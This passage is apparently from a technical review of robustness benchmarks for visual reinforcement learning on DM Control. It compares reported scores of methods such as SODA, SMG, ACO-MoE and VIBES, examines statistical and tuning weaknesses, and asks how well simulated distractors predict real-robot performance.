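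| Method and origin of scores | video_hard, three tasks | color_hard, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SODA, original runs | 527 | 796 |
| SODA, as listed in 2026 | 309 | 591 |
| SMG | 844 | 796 |
| ACO-MoE | 912 | 811 |

On video_hard, SMG's lead over SODA shrinks from 535 to 317 points with SODA's original scores, which is still a large gain. On color_hard, SMG's lead disappears, and ACO-MoE is ahead of the original SODA by only 15 points. So most of the apparent progress on new colours since 2020 depends on which SODA scores one accepts.

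A smaller training batch may be part of the reason. Hansen and Wang used 128 examples for reinforcement learning and 256 for SODA's own loss, while the later researchers used 64 for every method. The later researchers also trained for half as long on Walker Stand, because agents learn it faster. No experiment separates these possible causes from other differences in the code.

The re-run also makes SODA's original gain seem smaller. On the four video_easy tasks that both papers cover, Hansen and Wang's SODA averaged 794, and their agent with random crop averaged 531. In the later runs, SODA averaged 669 and DrQ, which uses small random shifts, averaged 686. SODA kept an advantage only on video_hard.

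### Scores on the Distracting Control Suite

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* compares agents trained with distractors present, so their scores should not be ranked with those of agents trained without them. The results are for the easy setting, where the camera, colours and backgrounds all change, after 500,000 steps. The paper's own runs test agents on video clips they did not see in training, but the 2021 scores it copies may come from clips the agents had already seen.

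| Agent | Year of method | Origin of score | Mean of six tasks | Reacher Easy | Walker Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, random crop | 2020 | Copied | 270 | 173 | 249 |
| QT-Opt, random crop | 2020 | Copied | 343 | 428 | 109 |
| CURL | 2020 | Copied | 391 | 253 | 678 |
| CoRe | 2021 | Copied | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | New clips | 277 | 332 | 547 |
| HRSSM | 2024 | New clips | 599 | 598 | 611 |
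| VIBES without adversary | 2026 | New clips | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES | 2026 | New clips | 701 | 930 | 574 |

CoRe learns by matching the encoding it predicts to the one it then observes. HRSSM adds random masking and a learned distance between states to DreamerV3. Both reached about 600, so if CoRe's copied score is comparable, the largest gain came as early as 2021.

VIBES leads HRSSM by 102 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). More than half of this lead comes from Reacher Easy, the only task where the difference is significant on its own. The paper suggests that other methods neglect Reacher's target because the agent's actions do not move it. VIBES has to represent the target because the reward depends on it. This explanation fits *STARWM*, which had difficulty with the same target when it relied on inverse dynamics and temporal contrast. But VIBES also does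 well in Reacher without its adversary, so reward prediction and the limited encoding seem to be enough there.

In Walker Walk, CoRe still has the best score in the comparison, and its lead over VIBES is significant. Choosing the best agent for each task gives an average of 736, compared with 701 for VIBES alone. In 2021, soft actor-critic with random crop averaged 836 on the plain versions of the same six tasks after the same number of steps, so a visible gap remains even in the easy setting. The comparison includes no new scores at medium difficulty, where the agents of 2021 barely beat blind ones.

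Islam and Huber also report that their masked agent consistently outperforms DreamerV3 on this suite. DreamerV3's average is fairly low, at 277, so beating it does not show that a method is competitive with VIBES or HRSSM.

The ranking of methods can also change between benchmarks that train on plain images. Park and colleagues used the RL-ViGen protocol, which averages returns over seven types of distraction. SRM averaged 752 on six DM Control tasks and SVEA averaged 726, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. But on video_hard, SVEA leads SRM by 426 to 239. VIGOR had the best average under RL-ViGen, 778, but its lead over SRM was only 3.4%. Its lead was larger on simulated robot-arm tasks, where it averaged 132 and SRM averaged 92.

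### When training images resemble the test

A photograph blended over an image of a robot looks somewhat like a robot in front of a video. An agent trained on these overlays may therefore do well on video backgrounds without having learned to cope with unfamiliar scenes in general.

Hansen and Wang's results allow a partial test because they tried overlay and convolution, each with and without SODA's loss. The table shows average scores across their five tasks on video_easy. Soft actor-critic with random crop alone averaged 521.

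| Alteration | Policy learns directly from altered images | SODA |
|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 277 | 583 |
| Random overlay | 743 | 810 |

Among agents trained with SODA's loss, replacing random convolution with random overlay as the image augmentation raised the average score by 227 points. In Cartpole Swingup, the score rose from 474 to 758. Adding SODA's loss to an agent already trained on overlays raised the average by only 67 points, so most of SODA's advantage over random crop came from the overlaid images. The loss helped much more with convolution, where an agent trained without it could hardly learn its task.

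Hansen and Wang reply that overlays also helped on random colours, although an overlay looks little like a recoloured scene.

The reply has some merit, but overlays do change colours. With α = 0.5, a robot pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120 under a photograph pixel of brightness 40. A photograph of a forest makes much of the robot greener, and one of a sunset makes it redder. The agent therefore sees the robot in many colours during training, although the change varies across the robot, whereas in color_hard it is uniform.

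Results on the simulated cube-pushing task are further evidence that overlay does more than make an agent familiar with one kind of image. SODA with convolution scored 14.4 in training but only 1.4 when the colours, camera, lighting and textures changed. SODA with overlay kept most of its return, even though convolution looks closer to this test. The variety of the overlaid photographs may matter more than their resemblance to the test images.

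SMG's training images resemble the test conditions more closely. SMG pastes the robot in front of random pictures, which its paper says "simulates the video-background setting", and this removes the floor just as video_hard does. Its high scores on video_hard are good evidence that an agent can learn to separate a robot from its background without seeing the test videos, but weaker evidence that it would handle a kind of change its designers had not anticipated.

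SMG did do well on one test that looked less like its training. In a simulated task where an arm has to put a peg into a box, the researchers changed the colours and textures of the background and table. SMG scored 237 in the training scene and between 219 and 237 in five altered scenes. The researchers trained the other methods with random convolution because it suited these scenes better, but the best of them averaged 116 across the training scene and the five altered ones.

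Park and colleagues call VIGOR's robustness "augmentation-agnostic" because it kept much of its performance when they replaced overlays with other augmentations. But its performance on video backgrounds fell sharply with random convolution, and it was weak under large camera changes, which suggests that the choice of augmentation still determines which changes an agent can tolerate.

### How ACO-MoE learned from the benchmark

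ACO-MoE is a network that processes each image before it reaches the controller. It repairs the colours, predicts a mask for the robot and other relevant objects, and blacks out everything else. To train it, Fang and colleagues pair each clean image with a damaged version of the same moment. Some contain simulated rain, noise or blur, and others come from the benchmark's own colour and video settings.

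They generated 5,000 samples per task and divided them at random, 90% for training and 10% for validation. Because they split the data by image, frames from one video can fall into both parts, so the validation images do not test the network on new videos. Reserving some videos for the final scores would be a stricter test, but the network would still have trained on the same kind of distractor in the same tasks.

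The network also benefits from outside vision models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short descriptions of the relevant objects in each task, such as "orange cylinders" for Walker Run. SAM 3.1, a segmentation model, used these descriptions to mark the objects in the clean images, and Claude reviewed the results and revised the descriptions. Neither model runs at test time, but the masks reflect what both models had learned about objects.

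Most of ACO-MoE's advantage on video_hard comes from these masks. Its mean return fell by 57.4% when Fang and colleagues trained the network to repair colours but not to predict masks, and by 10.5% when they trained it to predict masks but not to repair colours. The benchmark replaces what is behind the robot and leaves the robot itself untouched, so once a network can cut out the robot accurately, the controller receives almost the same image as in training.

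Fang and colleagues tested ACO-MoE in eight DM Control tasks on six kinds of image damage absent from its training. The controller averaged 769 on clean images. With ACO-MoE, it averaged 744 under shot noise (the grain of a camera in weak light), 646 with part of the image covered and 536 under defocus blur. The training images had included another kind of noise and another kind of blur, so similarity to the training images does not fully explain the differences between these scores. The results are better evidence of generalization than the 797 on video_hard, though none of the six changes puts a new moving scene behind the robot. Researchers have also tried ACO-MoE and MaDi on real robot arms.

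### Few tasks, few runs and reused videos

A single task can decide the ranking on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. On video_hard, ACO-MoE averages 48 points more than SMG over five tasks. Without Cheetah Run, SMG averages 861, FTR 841 and ACO-MoE 807, so SMG and ACO-MoE swap first and last place among the three.

ACO-MoE's lead over FTR is even less certain. Its margin averages 36 across the five tasks, but ranges from −414 in Finger Spin to +315 in Cheetah Run. Treating the five tasks as a sample of all the tasks that could have been chosen gives a standard error of about 124 for that mean. Five tasks are too few to tell which method would do better on another task.

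Fang and colleagues report the average as 797 ± 189, where 189 is the spread between tasks. It doesn't measure how much the score would change if they trained the agents again, but their tests of individual components give some idea. In those tests, the full ACO-MoE scores 700 in Cartpole Swingup on video_hard, compared with 845 in the main results. Its average over the five tasks is 776, which would reduce the lead over FTR to 14 points. On color_hard, its average is 771, compared with 806 in the main results.

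These papers usually report results over four or five seeds per method. In Hansen and Wang's runs, SODA's return in Walker Walk on video_hard had a standard deviation of 72 over five seeds, which gives a standard error of about 32. If a researcher tried ten equally good versions of a method on this task and published the best score, it would be about 50 points too high on average, because the best of ten measurements lies on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value.

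The benchmark has no separate videos for tuning, which makes this kind of selection easy. The SMG and ACO-MoE papers both compare versions of their method directly on video_hard. Such comparisons help explain a method, but if they also guide its design, the test videos have in effect been used to develop it. Researchers have used the same benchmark since 2020, so later methods may also reuse design choices that worked on it in earlier papers.

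Some methods also need task-specific choices. ACO-MoE's object descriptions differ from task to task, and SMG needs a target for the robot's share of the image, though its researchers found that the exact value mattered little. Fang and colleagues and SMG's researchers may have tuned their baselines less carefully than their own methods, as SODA's lower scores suggest. A stricter comparison would fix every setting on a few tasks and clips, then test all the methods once on tasks and clips that nobody had used before.

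## How far the perturbations resemble real-world distraction

Robots outside the laboratory encounter new viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and researchers can readily vary all of these in a simulator. Stone and colleagues add that simulated benchmarks are easy to distribute, quick to train on and exactly repeatable. They consider plain DM Control a poor proxy for learning on real robots and hope their own suite can be "a useful proxy for learning visual control in the real world".

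"The Distracting Control Suite" does not include a test on a robot, and it does not base the strength of its perturbations on measurements of real scenes. It sets the easy and medium levels by trying out the algorithms of the time. A camera angle of 9 degrees and four background videos therefore made a suitable test for agents in 2021, but these values are weak evidence of how much a real robot's view changes.

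A distractor can move like real clutter but differ from it in other ways. The table compares video backgrounds, the typical distractor in these suites, with real clutter.

| Property in the benchmarks | Real counterexample | Benchmark compared with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the robot's state, actions and reward | The robot's own shadow | Easier |
| Stays behind the robot and never hides it | A person walking between the camera and the robot | Easier |
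| Casts no light or shadow on the robot | A coloured lamp | Easier |
| Never touches the robot or changes the physics | A patterned tablecloth that adds friction | Easier |
| Replaces most of the picture at once | A lamp that someone has moved | Harder |
| Appears after training in a single fixed scene | A robot trained in several rooms | Harder |

### Distractors that depend on the robot

A robot's shadow moves with it, so an agent cannot filter out the shadow as something outside its control. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built a version of DM Control in which the background similarly depends on the agent's actions. They prepared 2,500 backgrounds, each a 16-by-16 grid of randomly coloured cells. The time in the episode (625 possible values) and the first number of the agent's last action (sorted into four ranges) determine which grid appears.

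Four existing world models, DreamerV3, TIA, Denoised MDP and DreamerPro, all did poorly on Cheetah Run and Hopper Stand, although the last three have features meant to deal with distractors. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the grids accurately but not the cheetah. DrQ-v2, an agent without a world model, lost some return but remained fairly robust.

A filter based on inverse dynamics should also have trouble removing this distractor. The next background partly reveals the agent's action, so training an encoder to infer actions encourages it to keep the background. Hutson and colleagues instead penalise the image encoder for carrying information about the last action, which the world model already receives directly. They also make the model's reconstruction most accurate for the objects that most affect the policy's actions. They report a twofold improvement in robustness, with wide variation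 between runs.

The grids depend on the robot, as a shadow does, but they look nothing like a shadow. A shadow covers a small area and has roughly the robot's shape. It can also show how far a foot is from the ground, so an agent may do better by using it than ignoring it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used look-alike robots to imitate traffic. Real traffic differs from a background video because a car can become relevant to the agent's reward by changing lanes, and its driver may react to what the agent does. The video never becomes relevant, so the agent loses nothing by learning to ignore it permanently.

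### Objects in front, light and contact

Distractors in the main suites do not cover the robot. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PAD, came closer to doing so by placing coloured shapes both in front of and behind the scene. The shapes could not touch anything. In Cartpole Swingup, soft actor-critic with random crop scored 815 with the shapes and 375 with video backgrounds, but in Ball in Cup Catch it scored lower with the shapes (177) than with video (393). The ball is small, so a shape might hide it or look like it, though the experiment did not test this.

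These results suggest that an agent's score with video backgrounds poorly predicts how well it handles loose objects. When an object hides part of the robot, filtering out distractions is not enough, because the agent also has to remember or infer what it can't see.

Video backgrounds also don't change the lighting of the scene, as real surroundings can. A video in the skybox is only a texture, so a bright frame does not brighten the robot. In a real room, a change of light affects the robot, the objects and the floor. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) shone coloured lamps on a real robot's workspace, which tinted the objects and added shadows. The robot's success rate at picking up objects fell from 91.7% to 83.3%.

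The suites deliberately leave out changes in physical contact so that a lower score points to a problem with perception. This makes them less realistic. In one of the real trials by Hansen and colleagues, for example, a patterned tablecloth distracted the robot visually and also greatly increased friction.

### Where the benchmarks are harder than reality

Video backgrounds change far more of the image than most everyday events do. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), which introduced TIA, reports that the video replaced 63% of the pixels in Walker, 77% in Hopper and 83% in Cheetah. In video_hard, the video also replaces the floor. A robot in a house or factory will encounter a moved lamp or a new tablecloth much more often than changes this large.

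Xie and colleagues measured how much several ordinary changes affected a real robot, a seven-jointed arm on a mobile base that followed instructions such as "pick pepsi can". Its policy learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations at three locations, all recorded with the head camera at the same angle. The researchers then changed one or two things at a time.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
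| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractor objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |
| New table texture and background | 55.6% |
| New table texture and distractor objects | 50.0% |

In Xie and colleagues' real-robot tests, new backgrounds did the least harm, whereas in the tests by Stone and colleagues they did the most. The comparison is uneven, because the real backgrounds were sheets of patterned paper and did not move. Xie and colleagues also think the result may be due to the many different backgrounds in their training data. In Factor World, their simulated benchmark, new backgrounds were harder to handle than changes in lighting or distractor objects, but easier than new table textures and camera positions. A robot with varied training data may therefore have much less trouble with backgrounds than an agent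 trained with only one.

Other results agree better with those from DM Control. The same patterned paper did much more harm on the table than on the wall behind it. Grigsby and Qi had likewise found that new floors ruined their agents' returns, while new lighting usually did little damage. Policies had difficulty with camera changes in both settings. Random crop also helped Xie and colleagues' policies cope with new objects, table textures and camera changes.

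The two lines of research give different results for combined changes. Stone and colleagues found that camera, colour and background changes together reduced performance more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. In Factor World, 16 of 21 pairs of changes were about as hard as the harder change alone, with success rates within 6% of each other, which is better than multiplying the effects would predict. This may be because Stone and colleagues' agents had to learn the task with all the distractors present, while the Factor World policies were exposed to the changes only after training.

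The real robot's results are too imprecise to settle the disagreement. For a new table texture with new objects, multiplying the separate effects predicts a success rate of 52.8% × 80.6 / 91.7 ≈ 46.4%, and the robot reached 50.0%. The 50.0% appears to come from 36 trials, which gives a standard error of about 8 points, more than the gap between the predicted and actual rates.

### More tasks and more kinds of change

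In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers who keep testing on the same few suites risk overfitting their methods to those suites. Their benchmark covers five types of task (locomotion, table-top manipulation, robotic hand control, driving and indoor navigation) and five types of change (visual appearance, camera view, lighting, scene layout and the robot's body). Agents train in one fixed scene and are then tested on the changes without further learning.

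The researchers put eight methods into a common framework, with five runs per task. No method did well everywhere:

| Change | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and lighting | Indoor navigation | PIE-G did best |
| Weather and lighting | Driving | SRM did best |
| Appearance and lighting | Robotic hand | PIE-G did best, especially in the hard setting |
| Large camera changes | Robotic hand | Almost every method except SGQN failed |
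| New road layouts | Driving | All methods did poorly |
| A different robot arm | Table-top manipulation | All methods did poorly |

SGQN's results show that a method can depend heavily on the typical DM Control view. SGQN focuses on the most influential pixels, which works well when the robot is in the middle of a fairly empty picture. In navigation and driving, the camera shows the scene from the agent's own position, so the picture contains no robot to separate from the background. SGQN did poorly in navigation, and its performance also dropped in visually rich driving scenes.

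The driving test also has a weakness that researchers had already found in MuJoCo tasks. DrQ seemed fairly robust there, but Yuan and colleagues suspect it had learned to take nearly the same actions whatever it saw.

Park and colleagues later used this protocol to test nine methods on DM Control and on simulated robot arms. The best three, VIGOR, SRM and SVEA, ranked in the same order on both, but SimGRL fell from fourth on DM Control to eighth on the robot arms. The rank correlation between the two sets of average scores is 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DM Control scores were therefore a useful but imperfect guide to performance even in another simulator.

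A real camera can also produce a bad image of an unchanged scene. Fang and colleagues built the Visual Degraded Control Suite to test this on DM Control, alongside their method ACO-MoE. The suite applies rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or JPEG compression to each rendered image. Rain and snow appear in front of the robot, and blur and noise affect the robot's own pixels, so it covers cases that a video background leaves out.

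Each kind of damage lasts five steps on average, because at each step it continues with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise changes to one of the other six. Its strength drifts slightly while it lasts. Over eight tasks, the damage lowered DreamerV3's mean return from 769 to 562. The return fell only from 974 to 915 in Walker Walk, but from 749 to 13 in Cheetah Run. ACO-MoE raised the mean to 730, recovering 81% of the loss.

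Switching between kinds of damage during an episode made the test harder for some agents. DreamerV3 averaged 594 when one kind of damage lasted the whole episode. FTR, which adapts to the test scenes, fell from 376 with constant damage to 316 with switching. ACO-MoE, which repairs each frame separately, showed no such drop.

The suite is still a rough imitation of bad weather and bad cameras. It redraws the raindrops and snowflakes at random in every frame, so they do not fall through the scene, and the rain does not make the ground slippery. It also picks a new direction for the blur each time, whereas real motion blur follows the movement of the camera or the object. On a robot that acts 20 times a second, five steps last a quarter of a second, and real weather does not turn from snow to haze that quickly.

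### Trials on real robots

Hansen and colleagues trained agents in simulation and moved them to a Kinova arm without calibrating the camera or the lighting. The arm had to reach a red disc in one task and push a cube onto the disc in the other. They tested the agents on a plain table that roughly matched the simulation, on a table with a patterned tablecloth, and under moving disco lights.

PAD keeps training its encoder on inverse dynamics during the test, since this needs no reward. The table compares it with ordinary soft actor-critic, domain randomization, and an agent that learned inverse dynamics in training but did not adapt during the test. Each percentage comes from 25 trials.

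| Task and scene | Soft actor-critic | Domain randomization | Inverse dynamics, no adaptation | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, tablecloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Push, plain table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Push, tablecloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

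Across the four scenes with a tablecloth or disco lights, PAD succeeded in 86% of trials, and the same agent without adaptation succeeded in 70%. This difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, so adaptation probably helped on the real arm.

It is less clear that PAD helped by improving perception, because the real scenes also differed from the simulation in friction, mass and the effect of each action. When the researchers changed only the physics and the arm's set-up in a simulated pushing task, the success rate under all the changes combined was 76% with PAD and 48% without adaptation. Part of PAD's advantage on the real arm may therefore come from coping with unfamiliar physics, which DM Control's distractor suites do not test.

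The trials also give mixed evidence on whether the benchmark predicts performance on a real robot. PAD did best on seven of the eight DM Control tasks with video backgrounds, and it had the best or joint best success rate in every real scene. Domain randomization scored lower than ordinary soft actor-critic on five of the eight video tasks, but it was never worse on the real arm. Over the four altered scenes, it succeeded in 72% of trials, against 60% for soft actor-critic. That gap is about 1.8 times the standard error, which is too small to show that the order really reversed, but someone choosing between the two by their video scores might have picked the worse one for the robot.

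Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, tested their masking method on a UR5, an industrial arm with a camera at its tip. The arm had to move the camera close to a red circle on a monitor. The agents trained on the arm for 100,000 steps with a plain screen. The researchers then tested them with five videos from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark playing around the circle. The table shows the average reward per step near the end of an episode, over five training runs.

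| Screen | Soft actor-critic | RAD | SVEA | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| Videos | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Share kept | 23% | 18% | 40% | 38% |

MaDi earned the most reward with the videos playing, and it often reached a nearly ideal final position, though more slowly than with a plain screen. It did not keep a larger share of its plain-screen reward than SVEA, the method it builds on, so its lead reflects better overall performance at the task rather than a smaller loss from distraction. SVEA's share is only a rough estimate, because its plain-screen reward varied widely between runs.

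The result is mildly encouraging for the benchmark, because MaDi and SVEA were also the best two of these four methods on video_easy in the same paper, in the same order. The test adds a real camera, real motors and a moving viewpoint, but it uses the same kind of distractor as the benchmark, a video playing behind the target, here on a real screen. The reward also depends on how many red pixels the camera sees, so a red object in a video could raise it.

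Fang and colleagues tested ACO-MoE on a six-jointed Piper arm. The arm's policy was π0.5, a three-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They adapted it to the robot with 193 demonstrations. ACO-MoE repaired the images from both cameras before the policy received them. Each cell gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Condition | Cube into box, no repair | Cube into box, ACO-MoE | Cup onto coaster, no repair | Cup onto coaster, ACO-MoE |
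|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

The gains are far too large to be due to chance, and they show that repairing images can restore a real robot's performance. They are weaker evidence of how well ACO-MoE would handle unfamiliar conditions, because it had trained on the same kinds of damage, applied to images from the same robot. The dim light was real, but software added the blur and noise to the camera images.

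The trials on the real arm also did not test the masking that gave ACO-MoE most of its advantage on video_hard. The researchers switched masking off and gave the policy the full repaired image. No trial put a new background behind the arm.

A further experiment with the same policy suggests that the degraded-image suite exaggerates some dangers. At the suite's standard strengths, the degradations changed the joint angles that π0.5 predicted by an average of 0.63 degrees. Two predictions from the same clean image differ by 0.65 degrees because the policy is partly random. At full strength, rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression changed the policy's error by at most 8%, while motion blur raised it by 134% and low light by 117%, so Fang and colleagues chose blur and low light for the trials.

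With switching damage, the unaided policy also succeeded in at least 8 of 10 real trials, although the same kind of test had reduced DreamerV3's return on DM Control by more than a quarter. A large loss on the suite therefore need not carry over to a modern robot policy. The contrast does not prove that the simulated damage is unrealistic, because the two controllers differ greatly in size and training data.

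### Whether scores predict real robustness

No published study appears to correlate scores on the DM Control distractor suites with robustness on real robots. The trials above each compare at most four methods, and none was designed to test a benchmark.

Researchers have compared newer simulators of robot arms with real robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated success at picking up objects with results from 752 real picking tasks and finds a correlation of 0.96. *RoboLab* (2026) finds that four policies rank in the same order in its simulator and in real tests, though this would happen by chance one time in 24.

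Both results concern general skill rather than robustness. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 30% of trials under normal conditions, both in simulation and on the robot. With a distractor, their success rates drop to 80%, 50% and 20% in simulation, and to 50%, 40% and 25% on the robot. The policies rank in the same order in both settings, so the rank correlation is 1. But the best policy loses the smallest share of its success in simulation (11%, against 17% and 33%) and the largest share on the robot (44%, against 33% and 17%). A benchmark can therefore correctly identify the best policy without identifying the one that copes best with distraction.

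In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing study. They adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated joints until the arm moved like the real one, and built a simulated scene resembling their laboratory. They then ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, with three policies, seven tasks and five perturbations. Progress through the task in simulation correlated strongly with progress in reality, both overall and under each perturbation separately. Some of this correlation could arise because certain tasks are harder in both settings, so it would be useful to correlate the drops in progress caused by the perturbations as well.

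A similar study of the DM Control suites would need a task that exists both in simulation and on a real device. A laboratory can build a cart with a pole or use an arm for a reaching task, but no real robot matches the simulated cheetah. Researchers would train perhaps eight methods and measure each on clean images and under every perturbation, both in simulation and on the real device. A screen behind the device could show the benchmark's videos, and the researchers could turn the camera by the same angles, cover surfaces with patterned paper and change the lamps. They should also include a hand passing in front of the camera, which the suites leave out. For each perturbation, they would then compare the share of performance each method loses in simulation with the share it loses in reality.

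The number of trials is the main obstacle. If two methods each succeed about half the time, a difference of 10 points reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 trials per method. Testing eight methods under clean conditions and four perturbations would then take 8 × 5 × 200 = 8,000 real trials, ten times as many pairs as Sedlacek and colleagues ran. Starting every method from the same positions would reduce the noise, as would scoring partial progress, which they did. With eight methods, the rank correlation would still have to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

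Training with distractors present would take even more effort, because each agent would have to learn on the real device. *RePo* (2023) trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to reach a goal in a furnished room. It gave each method 10,000 steps, a fiftieth of the usual 500,000 on DM Control, and measured the reward with a ceiling camera. A first study could avoid this effort by training all agents in simulation and using the real device only for tests.
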